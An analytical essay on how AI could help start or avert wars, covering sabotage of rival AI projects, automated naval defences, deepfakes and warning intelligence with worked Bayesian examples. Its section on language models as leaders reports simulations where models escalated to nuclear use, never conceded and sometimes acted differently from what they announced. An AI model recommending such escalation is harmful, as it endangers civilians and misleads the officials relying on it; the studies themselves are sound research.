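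Software is easy to copy, so destroying a data centre need not destroy the model inside it, although a copy is little use for further training without enough chips. Developers also save their progress regularly during training. If they save every six hours, they lose an average of three hours' work in a crash, plus the time needed to restart. Covert corruption is a much more serious threat to a project than deleting its files, because it can spoil the saved copies too. If an attacker corrupts a run on day 10 and engineers find the problem on day 70, they may have to throw away 60 days of work.

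Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their weights from theft by terrorists, but MAIM depends on those companies remaining vulnerable to sabotage by rival states. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to let states in. That may be possible, because states have far better hackers than terrorists do, but it would be hard to maintain that level of security on purpose, especially as AI makes hacking easier.

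The most serious objection is that sabotage might start the war it was meant to prevent. In a March 2025 commentary, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens a state for attacking, whereas MAIM threatens a state for building something on its own territory, which is closer to preventive war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high, though this rating supports their own proposal, an internationally agreed halt to advanced AI development, which they rate as low-risk.

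Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by building data centres far from cities and by improving cyber attacks so that states have less reason to use missiles. These measures would limit casualties, and states seem to have rarely answered cyber attacks with force over the past two decades. But none of those attacks threatened what a government saw as its best chance of lasting military superiority, so states may respond differently to one that did.

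States have not agreed on what would justify an attack. Generous and colleagues say it is unclear where states' red lines on AI are, how escalatory a strike on AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. That would help, but it weakens a main attraction of their scheme, which is that it should work without lengthy treaty negotiations. States that could agree on all of this might also be able to agree on limits to AI.

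### A fight over AI and a war that uses AI

In a war that uses AI, the two sides are fighting over something else, such as territory or a government. An attack on data centres or their links would probably come within hours of the first missiles, and the victim would soon know it was part of the war. A fight over AI itself could begin without any other dispute reaching a crisis, because a government might act on a forecast of what its rival was about to build.

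Suppose leaders think there is a chance p that a rival's project will give it a decisive advantage, which would cost them V. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s, but it would start a war with probability w, at a cost of W. Sabotage looks worthwhile if

s × p × V > w × W

Let s be one half, and suppose the leaders consider both outcomes equally bad. If they put p at 10%, they should attack only if the risk of war is below 5%. If a new intelligence report raises p to 60%, they could accept a risk of up to 30%, even though the rival may have done nothing new. AI companies also have commercial reasons to advertise rapid progress, and a foreign government may take their claims seriously.

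The first attack might look like a technical failure, because large training runs are often interrupted. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about 54 times a week. If such failures are independent, the weekly number would normally vary by about seven, the square root of 54. A saboteur who caused 10% more failures would add only five or six a week, which engineers could easily mistake for bad luck.

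But 10% more interruptions would have delayed Meta's run by less than 1% of its schedule, because the run kept training more than 90% of the time. A saboteur who wanted a delay of months would have to cause far more crashes and risk discovery, or corrupt the training without anyone noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without sabotage, which would help to hide such corruption.

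The same uncertainty could make an accident look like an attack. Kunertova warns that as military AI becomes more complex, foreign interference will be harder to tell from system failure. If a major training run went badly wrong during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Washington or Beijing who already expected sabotage would probably suspect the other government. Engineers might need weeks to trace the problem to a faulty batch of chips.

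## How AI advice, automation and forged evidence could start a war

Leaders in a military crisis may have only hours or minutes to find out what happened, while a government that suspects sabotage of an AI project may have weeks. Erskine and Miller's *Computer Says, “War”* describes two ways AI could influence a decision to use force, through advice to leaders and through weapons that defend themselves automatically. AI could also influence the decision through forged evidence, which can mislead even leaders who use no AI themselves.

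### Language models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, 329 turns in all. In each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

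In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those the simulation had randomly made a model's move more extreme to imitate an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

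League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results from a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. But their AI players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation more than the models' tendencies do. However, they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

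The largest set of answers comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), a project of CSIS and Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of 380,560 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, 8% to 23% of answers were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, depending on the model. Under 2% were to actually use them.

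Payne's 95% and this 2% are less contradictory than they look, because one is a rate per game and the other a rate per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions by the two sides. With a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the goals and the presence of an opponent who hits back.

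Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. The language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a one-move game against an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game made launching the winning move and did not mention civilians, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a real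 crisis.

### What moves a model towards war

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) studied the decision to invade, which is closer to how most wars begin. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as expected deaths and public support, to make 640 versions. For each version, he asked GPT-4o-mini 100 times whether to invade, on a scale from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average answer was 34.9, and 20.8% of answers were above 50.

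Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of quick victory raised it by about 23. Heavy civilian deaths in the invaded country lowered it by only 6. He also tested four other models in one of the scenarios, and the average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. All of these models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than how much the chance of victory raised them.

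Leaders often badly misjudge their chance of victory. Russia expected to take over Ukraine within days in 2022. If Russian officials had given that forecast to a model like this one, its advice would probably have been more favourable to an invasion, and it would have looked independent even though it was based on their own mistake.

In a later experiment, reported in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 simple games. Each turn, a player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing.

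| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of turns | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten turns | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Most wars in the two-player game began on the first turn. Messages helped even though players were free to lie in them.

Not every study finds models aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models acted much like people in the first rounds but less so later. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation.

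Two earlier studies started this line of research. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), all five models tested showed some escalation. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that models and human experts largely agreed in a US–China crisis, but that the models were more aggressive in some versions.

### From games to governments

None of these experiments shows how a government would behave, because no government lets a language model decide on war. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for people who also hear from generals, diplomats and allies. Multiple-choice tests leave out much of what these people do, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks that games between models reveal little about nuclear conflicts that people control.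 Matlin (2026) says in *Position* that wargames relying on language models should not inform plans or policy unless outsiders can audit the case for their safety.

But some officials already use such tools. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that the top American general in South Korea said he regularly consulted ChatGPT to help with command decisions. A CIA (2025) journal described a wargame that paired six people with AI agents to see whether conversational AI could help intelligence officers.

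Leaders can also ignore good advice. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points to two games that senior members of the Johnson administration played in 1964. The games showed that a war in Vietnam would be long and expensive and that gradual escalation would not work. The players still went on to recommend those policies. An AI adviser, whether cautious or aggressive, might have had as little effect. I think the greater danger is a model whose advice supports what leaders already want to do.

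### People playing with AI weapons

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider described a series of her own games, with 580 human players, about cyber attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The danger came from unjustified confidence, which fits Healey and Jervis's warning about leaders who think cyber attacks are safe. Cyber operations didn't make the players more fearful or uncertain.

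About 300 people have played her newer game, in which a US–China crisis involves a new AI-enabled weapon that later goes wrong. Players generally distrusted the AI and kept people in control, even when this somewhat reduced effectiveness. Language models that played the same game also mostly chose some human control.

Keating played on the Chinese side. His team could switch on a system that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and had been 95% accurate in tests. They switched it on but required a person to approve each shot. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard. The game's designers had scripted the malfunction, so the game tests how people react to such an accident, not how likely one is.

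CSIS ran games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the amount of AI a rival used had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is mild evidence against the fear that a rival's AI will by itself frighten leaders into attacking, though the players knew that nobody would die.

### How two automated defences could answer each other

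Suppose American and Chinese warships are 30 kilometres apart near Taiwan. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second would cover that distance in 30 seconds, so both crews have switched their defences to automatic.

1. A Chinese drone loses its satellite signal and drifts towards an American ship. The ship's software mistakes it for a missile and fires an interceptor.
2. A Chinese ship's radar detects the launch. Some American interceptors can also hit ships, so the Chinese software treats it as an attack. It fires at the interceptor and, if its rules allow, at the ship that launched it.
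3. The American software now detects a real missile. It fires back and alerts nearby ships, whose defences join in.
4. Both captains learn within two minutes that they are in a battle, and each ship's records show the other side attacking first.

Whether this dies out depends on how many new shots each shot provokes. If the average is r, and r is below one, a single mistaken shot leads to

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

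shots in total. That is 2 shots if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is above one, the exchange can grow until somebody intervenes or the ships run out of missiles. Commanders can lower r by letting software shoot down incoming missiles but requiring a person to approve any shot at a ship. The price is that a crew under real attack may lose its chance to shoot back.

Even fairly accurate software would sometimes make the first mistake. If a system identifies each object correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of misidentifying at least one of 20 objects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the batteries' software mistook the planes for missiles, killing three airmen. The batteries faced no automated defences that could respond, so the accidents show how such a chain could start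 but not that it would continue.

People can stop an accident from starting a war. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. An automatic response could have done great harm, because both countries have nuclear weapons. But one missile in peacetime is easier to dismiss as an accident than one fired during a naval stand-off.

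Automation can also speed up a crisis even when people still approve every shot. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, described to Keating a hypothetical case in which a long-range American missile with a non-nuclear warhead fails to launch at a Chinese target. AI software then recommends firing from a submarine just off the coast instead. This is a sensible way to hit the target, but China would have seconds rather than minutes to work out whether the attack was nuclear.

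### The stock-market crash of 2010

People who worry about such a "flash war" usually compare it to 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% within minutes and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators found that one firm had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of share-index futures quickly, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

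The crash is good evidence that programs can react to one another in ways that none of their owners intended. It is weaker evidence of how such an episode would end at sea. The exchange could pause trading for everyone, and officials later cancelled thousands of the worst trades, but no outside authority can make two navies stop fighting, and a missile strike cannot be undone. In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger, because trading programs trade all day, while a ship's defences rarely fire and soon run out of missiles.

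### What American and Chinese policy allows

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must generally review new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack. These exempt systems are the most likely to react to each other in the example above.

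China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed what people expect of them. A ship's defensive system with an off switch would fall outside it, so neither country's policy rules out the exchange described above.

The commitments on nuclear weapons are clearer. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar. These promises cover the final decision but not the warnings and options that reach a leader beforehand. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the Pentagon seemed to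 have no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command systems.

A government might even automate its nuclear launch decisions on purpose. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses how this could make a threat more believable, since an enemy could no longer hope that the leader would lose their nerve. But removing the leader's chance to hold back would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

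### The fake surrender of March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It seemed to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The head didn't fit the body well and the voice was too deep. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky dismissed it in his own video the same day. No public account describes a Ukrainian unit surrendering because of it.

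The video's timing, as well as its poor quality, limited its effect. Ukrainians had been watching their real president almost daily for three weeks and knew that the army was still fighting. A better fake on 24 February, the first morning of the invasion, with telephone networks down, might have done more harm. Russia could have tried this but apparently did not.

### Fakes in the Iran wars and in South Asia

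AI-made video was far more common by the time Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found that the three most popular fake videos of that war had more than 100 million views in total. View counts don't show how many people believed the videos, or whether any officials did.

One fake did deceive journalists. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and a video that seemed to show the gate exploding appeared online during the attack. Several news organisations published it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later concluded that AI had probably produced the video and that it came from a network of fake accounts, most likely run by or for the Israeli government. The bombing was real, which made the video easier to believe.

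In February 2026, hackers sent plain-text messages through BadeSaba, a prayer app that people already trusted, without needing AI.

Keating writes that false material on both sides pushed India and Pakistan towards more aggressive positions during their brief conflict in May 2025. Several Indian news outlets reported an altered video as genuine. In it, Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit losing two aircraft. The fakes did not start the conflict, since missiles were already flying.

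### Whether a forgery has to be convincing

Older cases suggest that a crude fake can be enough to provoke a senior official. In December 2016, a website published an invented nuclear threat against Pakistan. It attributed the threat to an Israeli defence minister who had left office months before, so a simple check would have exposed the fake. Before anyone had checked, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and nothing further happened.

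In May 2017, hackers put false quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of the country's state news agency. Qatar denied them within hours, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them. About two weeks later, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and others cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders to it. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials thought the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. The governments that cut ties already had a long quarrel with Qatar, so they did not need the quotations to be convincing or unchallenged.

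Arriving first therefore matters most when the target has to act within minutes, as a commander might on hearing a forged order. A government that already wants a war needs at most a weak forgery. A forgery has to be good mainly when the attacker wants to persuade foreign governments, which have time to check it. The Nazis' staged attack at Gleiwitz in 1939 failed to persuade them. AI would make a better recording much cheaper to produce, but it would also make foreign governments more suspicious of any recording, including genuine ones.

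### How AI could slow a crisis

AI could also give leaders better information or more time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that carefully controlled AI could help prevent nuclear conflict. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that leaders could use simulations to learn where escalation tends to get out of control and where they could contain it. The models in those simulations would have to behave like real governments, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

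The evidence on using AI to check claims is mixed. In the June 2025 war, many people asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whether videos were real. Researchers at the Atlantic Council examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts and found that it sometimes gave contradictory answers about the same AI-made video. Deepfake-Eval-2024, which tested specialised detectors on fakes collected from social media, found that the freely available ones did far worse than on older laboratory examples. Both results are more than a year old. Newer systems may do better, but the fakes have also improved.

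Software seems more promising for catching a side's own mistakes, such as the outdated record behind the Minab school strike. Staff can run such checks before a crisis and without an enemy's cooperation, but the checks help only if commanders act on the results.

Identifying an attacker faster could stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country. But governments can sometimes name an attacker within days without today's AI tools, as they did after the attacks on Ukrainian banks in February 2022. Officials also have to decide whether to publish what they know, and they have to persuade others to believe it.

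A quick answer is also useless if the other side won't listen. When an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China refused the call.

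## Which early-warning signs would matter

A government has far more time to think if it notices preparations for an attack than if the first missile is its only warning. Warning intelligence is the work of looking for such preparations.

### Listing what an attacker has to do first

Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) traces the method to the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin led American analysts to list things a state might do before going to war. Grabo spent 30 years as a warning analyst at the US Defense Department, which kept using her textbook to train analysts after she retired.

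Analysts start by listing what an attacker would have to do. An army that means to invade has to bring units to the border, stock fuel and ammunition there, and prepare to treat the wounded. It will probably also requisition transport and tighten its secrecy. Analysts watch for these acts, which they call indicators, and judge them together because almost any one of them has an innocent explanation. Grabo recommends keeping a single chronology of military and political events, including those nobody can explain. She thought analysts who had followed a crisis for months usually understood it better than those who read only the latest reports, since new signs often become scarce just before an attack.

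Analysts can count tanks and check whether they have fuel. Political signs are less reliable, because a government needs to take very few political steps before attacking and can easily fake them, for example by offering talks the day before. But analysts can't tell what the tanks are for without understanding the other government's goals and how much risk it will accept. Grabo blamed most warning failures on misjudging such matters rather than on missing information.

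The method is better at showing that an attack is possible than at predicting its date. Preparations can take up to a year, but once troops are in place, leaders need to give the order only a few hours before the attack. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, use this to explain why warnings correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion but got the day wrong.

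### Ukraine, 2021–22

American and British intelligence saw the invasion of Ukraine coming about four months ahead. Units that had taken part in a Russian exercise in September 2021 stayed in Belarus instead of going home, and kept large stocks of ammunition there. Satellite photographs showed the support units that a long operation would need. Officials later saw medical supplies, including blood, moving towards the border.

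Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes less visible signs. Intercepted military messages never mentioned an invasion but made little sense unless one was planned. Russia was building up its reserves. Inside Ukraine, Russian recruiters were approaching drivers and junior officials as well as the senior people they usually targeted. William Burns, the CIA director, went to Moscow in November, spoke to President Putin by telephone, and came home believing Putin would invade.

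French, German, Polish and Ukrainian officials mostly disagreed. "We had all the same information about the troops at the border," said Etienne de Poncins, then French ambassador in Kyiv, but the two sides differed about what was in Putin's head. The doubters thought the Russian force was far too small. Even Russian estimates, which a Western service had obtained, expected 10% of Ukrainians to fight, or about four million people. Polish intelligence saw that the troops in Belarus were mostly new recruits who lacked training, fuel and ammunition. (The British report of large ammunition stocks in Belarus could also be true, if the shells were in depots and had not reached the units.)

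The doubters were right about the weakness of the Russian army, which failed to take Kyiv, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew about it too. Many also remembered the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003, and the Americans often hid where their information came from to protect their sources. A Russian build-up in spring 2021 had ended without an attack, so the next one looked like another bluff. President Zelensky played down the warnings partly because he feared that panic could wreck Ukraine's economy even if Russia never attacked.

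Several predicted dates for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, including 20 January and 16 February, passed without an attack. Estonia's foreign intelligence service was more accurate, publicly forecasting that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. Bruno Kahl, the head of German foreign intelligence, was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

The CIA and Britain's MI6 also made a serious mistake by expecting Russia to win quickly. In November 2021 Oleksiy Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, and it firmly refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between success and failure. The warning of Russia's invasion persuaded few of the people who most needed it, but it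 gave the United States and Britain time to prepare their response and help train Ukrainian troops.

### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather, but it assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the concept". Good Egyptian sources had supported it, and it had once been true. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to go to war without those weapons and seize only a strip of land across the Suez Canal.

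Egypt described its deployment as an exercise. It had called up reservists and sent them home about 20 times that year, so another call-up looked routine. Israel had put its forces on alert in the spring, at some expense, and no war had come. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely then, and being right made him more confident in October.

On 4 and 5 October, the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. An exercise was not a plausible reason for the evacuation, which alarmed several Israeli commanders, but Zeira still rated war as improbable. On the night of 5 October, an Egyptian source told the head of Mossad that the attack would begin the next day at sunset. The attack began at about 2 p.m., when most Israeli reservists were still at home.

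American analysts also expected no war. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes an official post-mortem from that December, which called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Israel's confidence had reassured them, because Israel knew its neighbours well and had the most to lose.

### RYaN

Israeli analysts explained danger signs away, but the Soviet Union made the opposite mistake in the 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence set up a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to spot signs of an attack in time. Much of the evidence about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain.

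Moscow told its officers in London to count the lights on at night in government buildings, follow the movements of senior officials, and find out whether blood banks were paying donors more, although British donors were not paid. Gordievsky said that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them. The reports seemed to confirm what Moscow already feared, and it asked for more. Officers would have sent much the same reports whether or not an attack was coming, so the reports were almost worthless as evidence.

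The KGB also had a computer model, which an American intelligence advisory board described in a secret 1990 review. The model scored Soviet strength against American strength, set at 100, using about 40,000 weighted items. The KGB regarded 60 as safe and anything below 40 as dangerous. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The score depended on weights that people at the KGB had chosen, although it looked precise.

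In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A 1990 review for the US president concluded that the Soviet fear was real and the danger serious. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never seriously expected an attack that autumn. Even if Miles is right, RYaN, the Soviet programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, was a poor way to check whether the fear was justified, because its officers had little reason to report anything reassuring.

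### How much a sign should change the estimate

A sign is strong evidence only if it rarely appears when no war is coming. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much difference this makes:

odds of war after the sign = odds of war before it × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that war comes, divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if war is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if war is not coming.

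Suppose analysts put the chance of war this month at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then see a surge in cyber attacks. If such a surge comes before 60% of wars but also happens in 20% of ordinary months, its likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 99, and the chance of war is

3 / (3 + 99) ≈ 2.9%

Now suppose that they see the rival's army moving blood to field hospitals near the border. If this also comes before 60% of wars but happens in only 2% of ordinary months, the ratio is 30. Starting again from 1%, the chance of war becomes

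30 / (30 + 99) ≈ 23%

The cyber surge hardly justifies waking a minister. The blood supplies do, although war is still less likely than not.

These ratios are invented, because there have been too few wars to measure them. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A 1% chance each month adds up to about 11% over a year, which is very high for most pairs of rivals. If analysts started from 0.1% a month, the blood supplies would raise their estimate only to 2.9%.

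A costly sign is better evidence because a government is less likely to pay for it if it doesn't plan to fight. Refrigerated red blood cells last only about six weeks, so an army that stores them at the border as a bluff has to keep replacing them. A bluffing government may still pay for this, so the ratio is 30 rather than 3,000.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. In this example, there are no blood supplies at the border before 40% of wars and in 98% of ordinary months. The ratio for their absence is 0.40 / 0.98 ≈ 0.41, which lowers the chance of war from 1% to about 0.4%. This depends on analysts correctly judging what an attacker needs. Polish intelligence reasonably lowered its estimate of the chance of an invasion when it saw badly supplied troops in Belarus, but Russia sent them into Ukraine anyway.

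### Signs that share a cause

Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only when the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't make another more likely except by making war more likely. Suppose in one week they see a surge in cyber attacks, interference with satellite navigation, and warships leaving port, each with a ratio of 3. Multiplying gives 27, which would raise a 1% chance of war to 21%.

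But a large naval exercise could produce all three signs. Suppose such an exercise precedes 90% of wars, takes place in 30% of ordinary months, and always produces all three. Seeing the signs together then shows only that an exercise is under way, so the combined ratio is 3 and the chance of war is 2.9%.

The correct rule for two signs, A and B, is

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B once A has appeared

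If interference follows a cyber surge 90% of the time before a war and 75% of the time otherwise, its likelihood ratio once the surge has appeared is only 1.2. The two signs together then have a ratio of 3.6, rather than the 9 they would have if they were independent.

Reports, like events, can share a cause. Grabo warned of "false confirmation", in which apparently separate sources repeat information from a single origin. In 1973, American analysts relied partly on Israel's judgement, so the two countries' agreement was weaker evidence than two independent opinions would have been.

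When several warning signs may share one cause, the best way to test this is to look for a sign that the cause would not produce. A military exercise explains ships at sea and radio noise, but not why advisers' families are leaving the country at short notice.

### Published frameworks for cyber warning

NATO's defence ministers agreed in June 2016 to recognise cyberspace as a domain of military operations (Ablon, Binnendijk and colleagues, 2019, *Operationalizing Cyberspace as a Military Domain*). RAND researchers have since tried to adapt older warning methods to cyber attacks. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) noted that NATO governments were widely unhappy about mostly reacting to attacks after they had happened. The researchers proposed a warning framework and applied it to a 2018 campaign in which Russian hackers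 sent deceptive emails to American government agencies, think-tanks and businesses.

The email campaign is a useful example of early-warning signs but a weak test of them. Researchers who already know that an attack happened can find the signs that came before it, but they learn little about how often the same signs would have raised a false alarm. No invasion accompanied the campaign, so it also can't show how to tell spying from the start of a war.

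INSA's *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* (2018) is more practical. INSA, an American association for people in intelligence and national security, proposed seven steps for any organisation:

1. Decide which systems, data and people matter most.
2. Pick the 10 to 15 most serious threats to them.
3. Work out at least two ways each attacker might proceed, the most likely and the most dangerous.
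4. Break each of these down into indicators.
5. Plan and rehearse a response to each indicator.
6. Give somebody the job of watching for each one.
7. Act when the signs appear, and keep the list up to date.

At the fourth step, INSA advises dropping indicators that would appear in many different scenarios. This is the idea behind the likelihood ratio, though INSA doesn't put numbers on it.

INSA's survey of government, business and academic experts found that practice was far from this. About 87% used some form of cyber threat intelligence, but only 31% used information about international politics. More than a fifth did not know how long their organisation took to respond to a warning. Nobody gave their organisation either of the two lowest scores for maturity, which INSA took as a sign of overconfidence.

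The framework is also meant only to warn a power company that it may soon be attacked, not to warn of war. To judge whether an invasion is coming, an analyst would have to combine that company's records with other firms' records and with reports about troops. More than half of the survey's respondents said slow information sharing was an obstacle.

The Cipher Brief's *History's Lesson Regarding Russian Cyber Warfare* suggests looking for signs earlier, in the places where hackers plan attacks. Before the 2008 attacks on Georgia, hackers studied their targets, held mock exercises and left traces in chat rooms. Monitoring those chat rooms might have given Georgia more notice of the cyber attacks. The traces would have been weaker evidence of an invasion, since Russian hackers also organised attacks on countries that Russia never invaded.

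### Thirteen signs

In the table, "documented" means observers saw the sign before or during the opening of a past war. "Inferred" means an attacker would have reason to act this way, but there is no clear precedent. The lead times are rough estimates.

| Sign | Lead time | Who can see it | Common innocent causes | Past case | How AI changes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipers appear where hackers used to spy | Hours to six weeks | Victims, security firms | Extortion, sabotage without war | Ukraine, 2022 | Faster preparation may shorten the warning | Documented |
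| Satellite navigation fails in a new area | Hours to days | Pilots, ships, satellite firms | Exercises, defence against drones | Ukraine's northern border, 2022 | Software can map interference quickly | Documented |
| Cable-repair ships leave normal work, or other ships linger over cables | Hours to weeks | Ship trackers, navies | Repairs, fishing, queues for a port | None before a war; in 1914 Britain acted after declaring it | Software can check thousands of ship tracks | Inferred |
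| Families of diplomats or advisers leave | Days | Airlines, journalists | Unrest, caution, political pressure | Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Little | Documented |
| Blood and field hospitals reach the border | Days to weeks | Satellites, intelligence services | Exercises, disasters | Ukraine, 2022 | Faster searches of satellite images | Documented |
| Fuel and ammunition pile up | Weeks to months | Satellites | Exercises, bluff | Ukraine, 2022 | Faster searches, but decoys may fool them | Documented |
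| Troops stay after an exercise ends | Weeks to months | Satellites, local residents | Pressure in negotiations | Ukraine, 2021–22 | Software can count vehicles every day | Documented |
| Recruiters approach drivers and junior officials | Up to a year | Counter-intelligence services | Ordinary spying, harassment | Ukraine, 2021 | Mass recruitment gets cheaper, so this becomes a weaker sign | Documented |
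| Telephones fail around key sites | Minutes | Operators, users | Faults, censorship | Kabul, 1979 | Software can compare outages faster | Documented |
| Computing power moves to military use | Days to weeks | Cloud companies and their customers | New products, exercises, shortages | None known | New sign | Inferred |
| AI companies suddenly limit access to models | Hours to weeks | Users | Safety concerns, legal disputes, shortages | None known | New sign | Inferred |
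| Data centres get air defences, guards or spare links | Months | Satellites, builders, neighbours | Crime, insurance, fear of attack | None known before a war | New sign | Inferred |
| Employers recall AI and cyber staff or keep them on site | Days to weeks | Colleagues, families | Deadlines, holidays cut short, secret products | None known for AI | New sign | Inferred |

HawkEye 360, an American company whose satellites locate radio signals, reported GPS interference near the border between Belarus and Ukraine shortly before the 2022 invasion. But interference around the Baltic has gone on for years without a war, which is a reason to give it little weight as a warning sign unless the area or the pattern is new.

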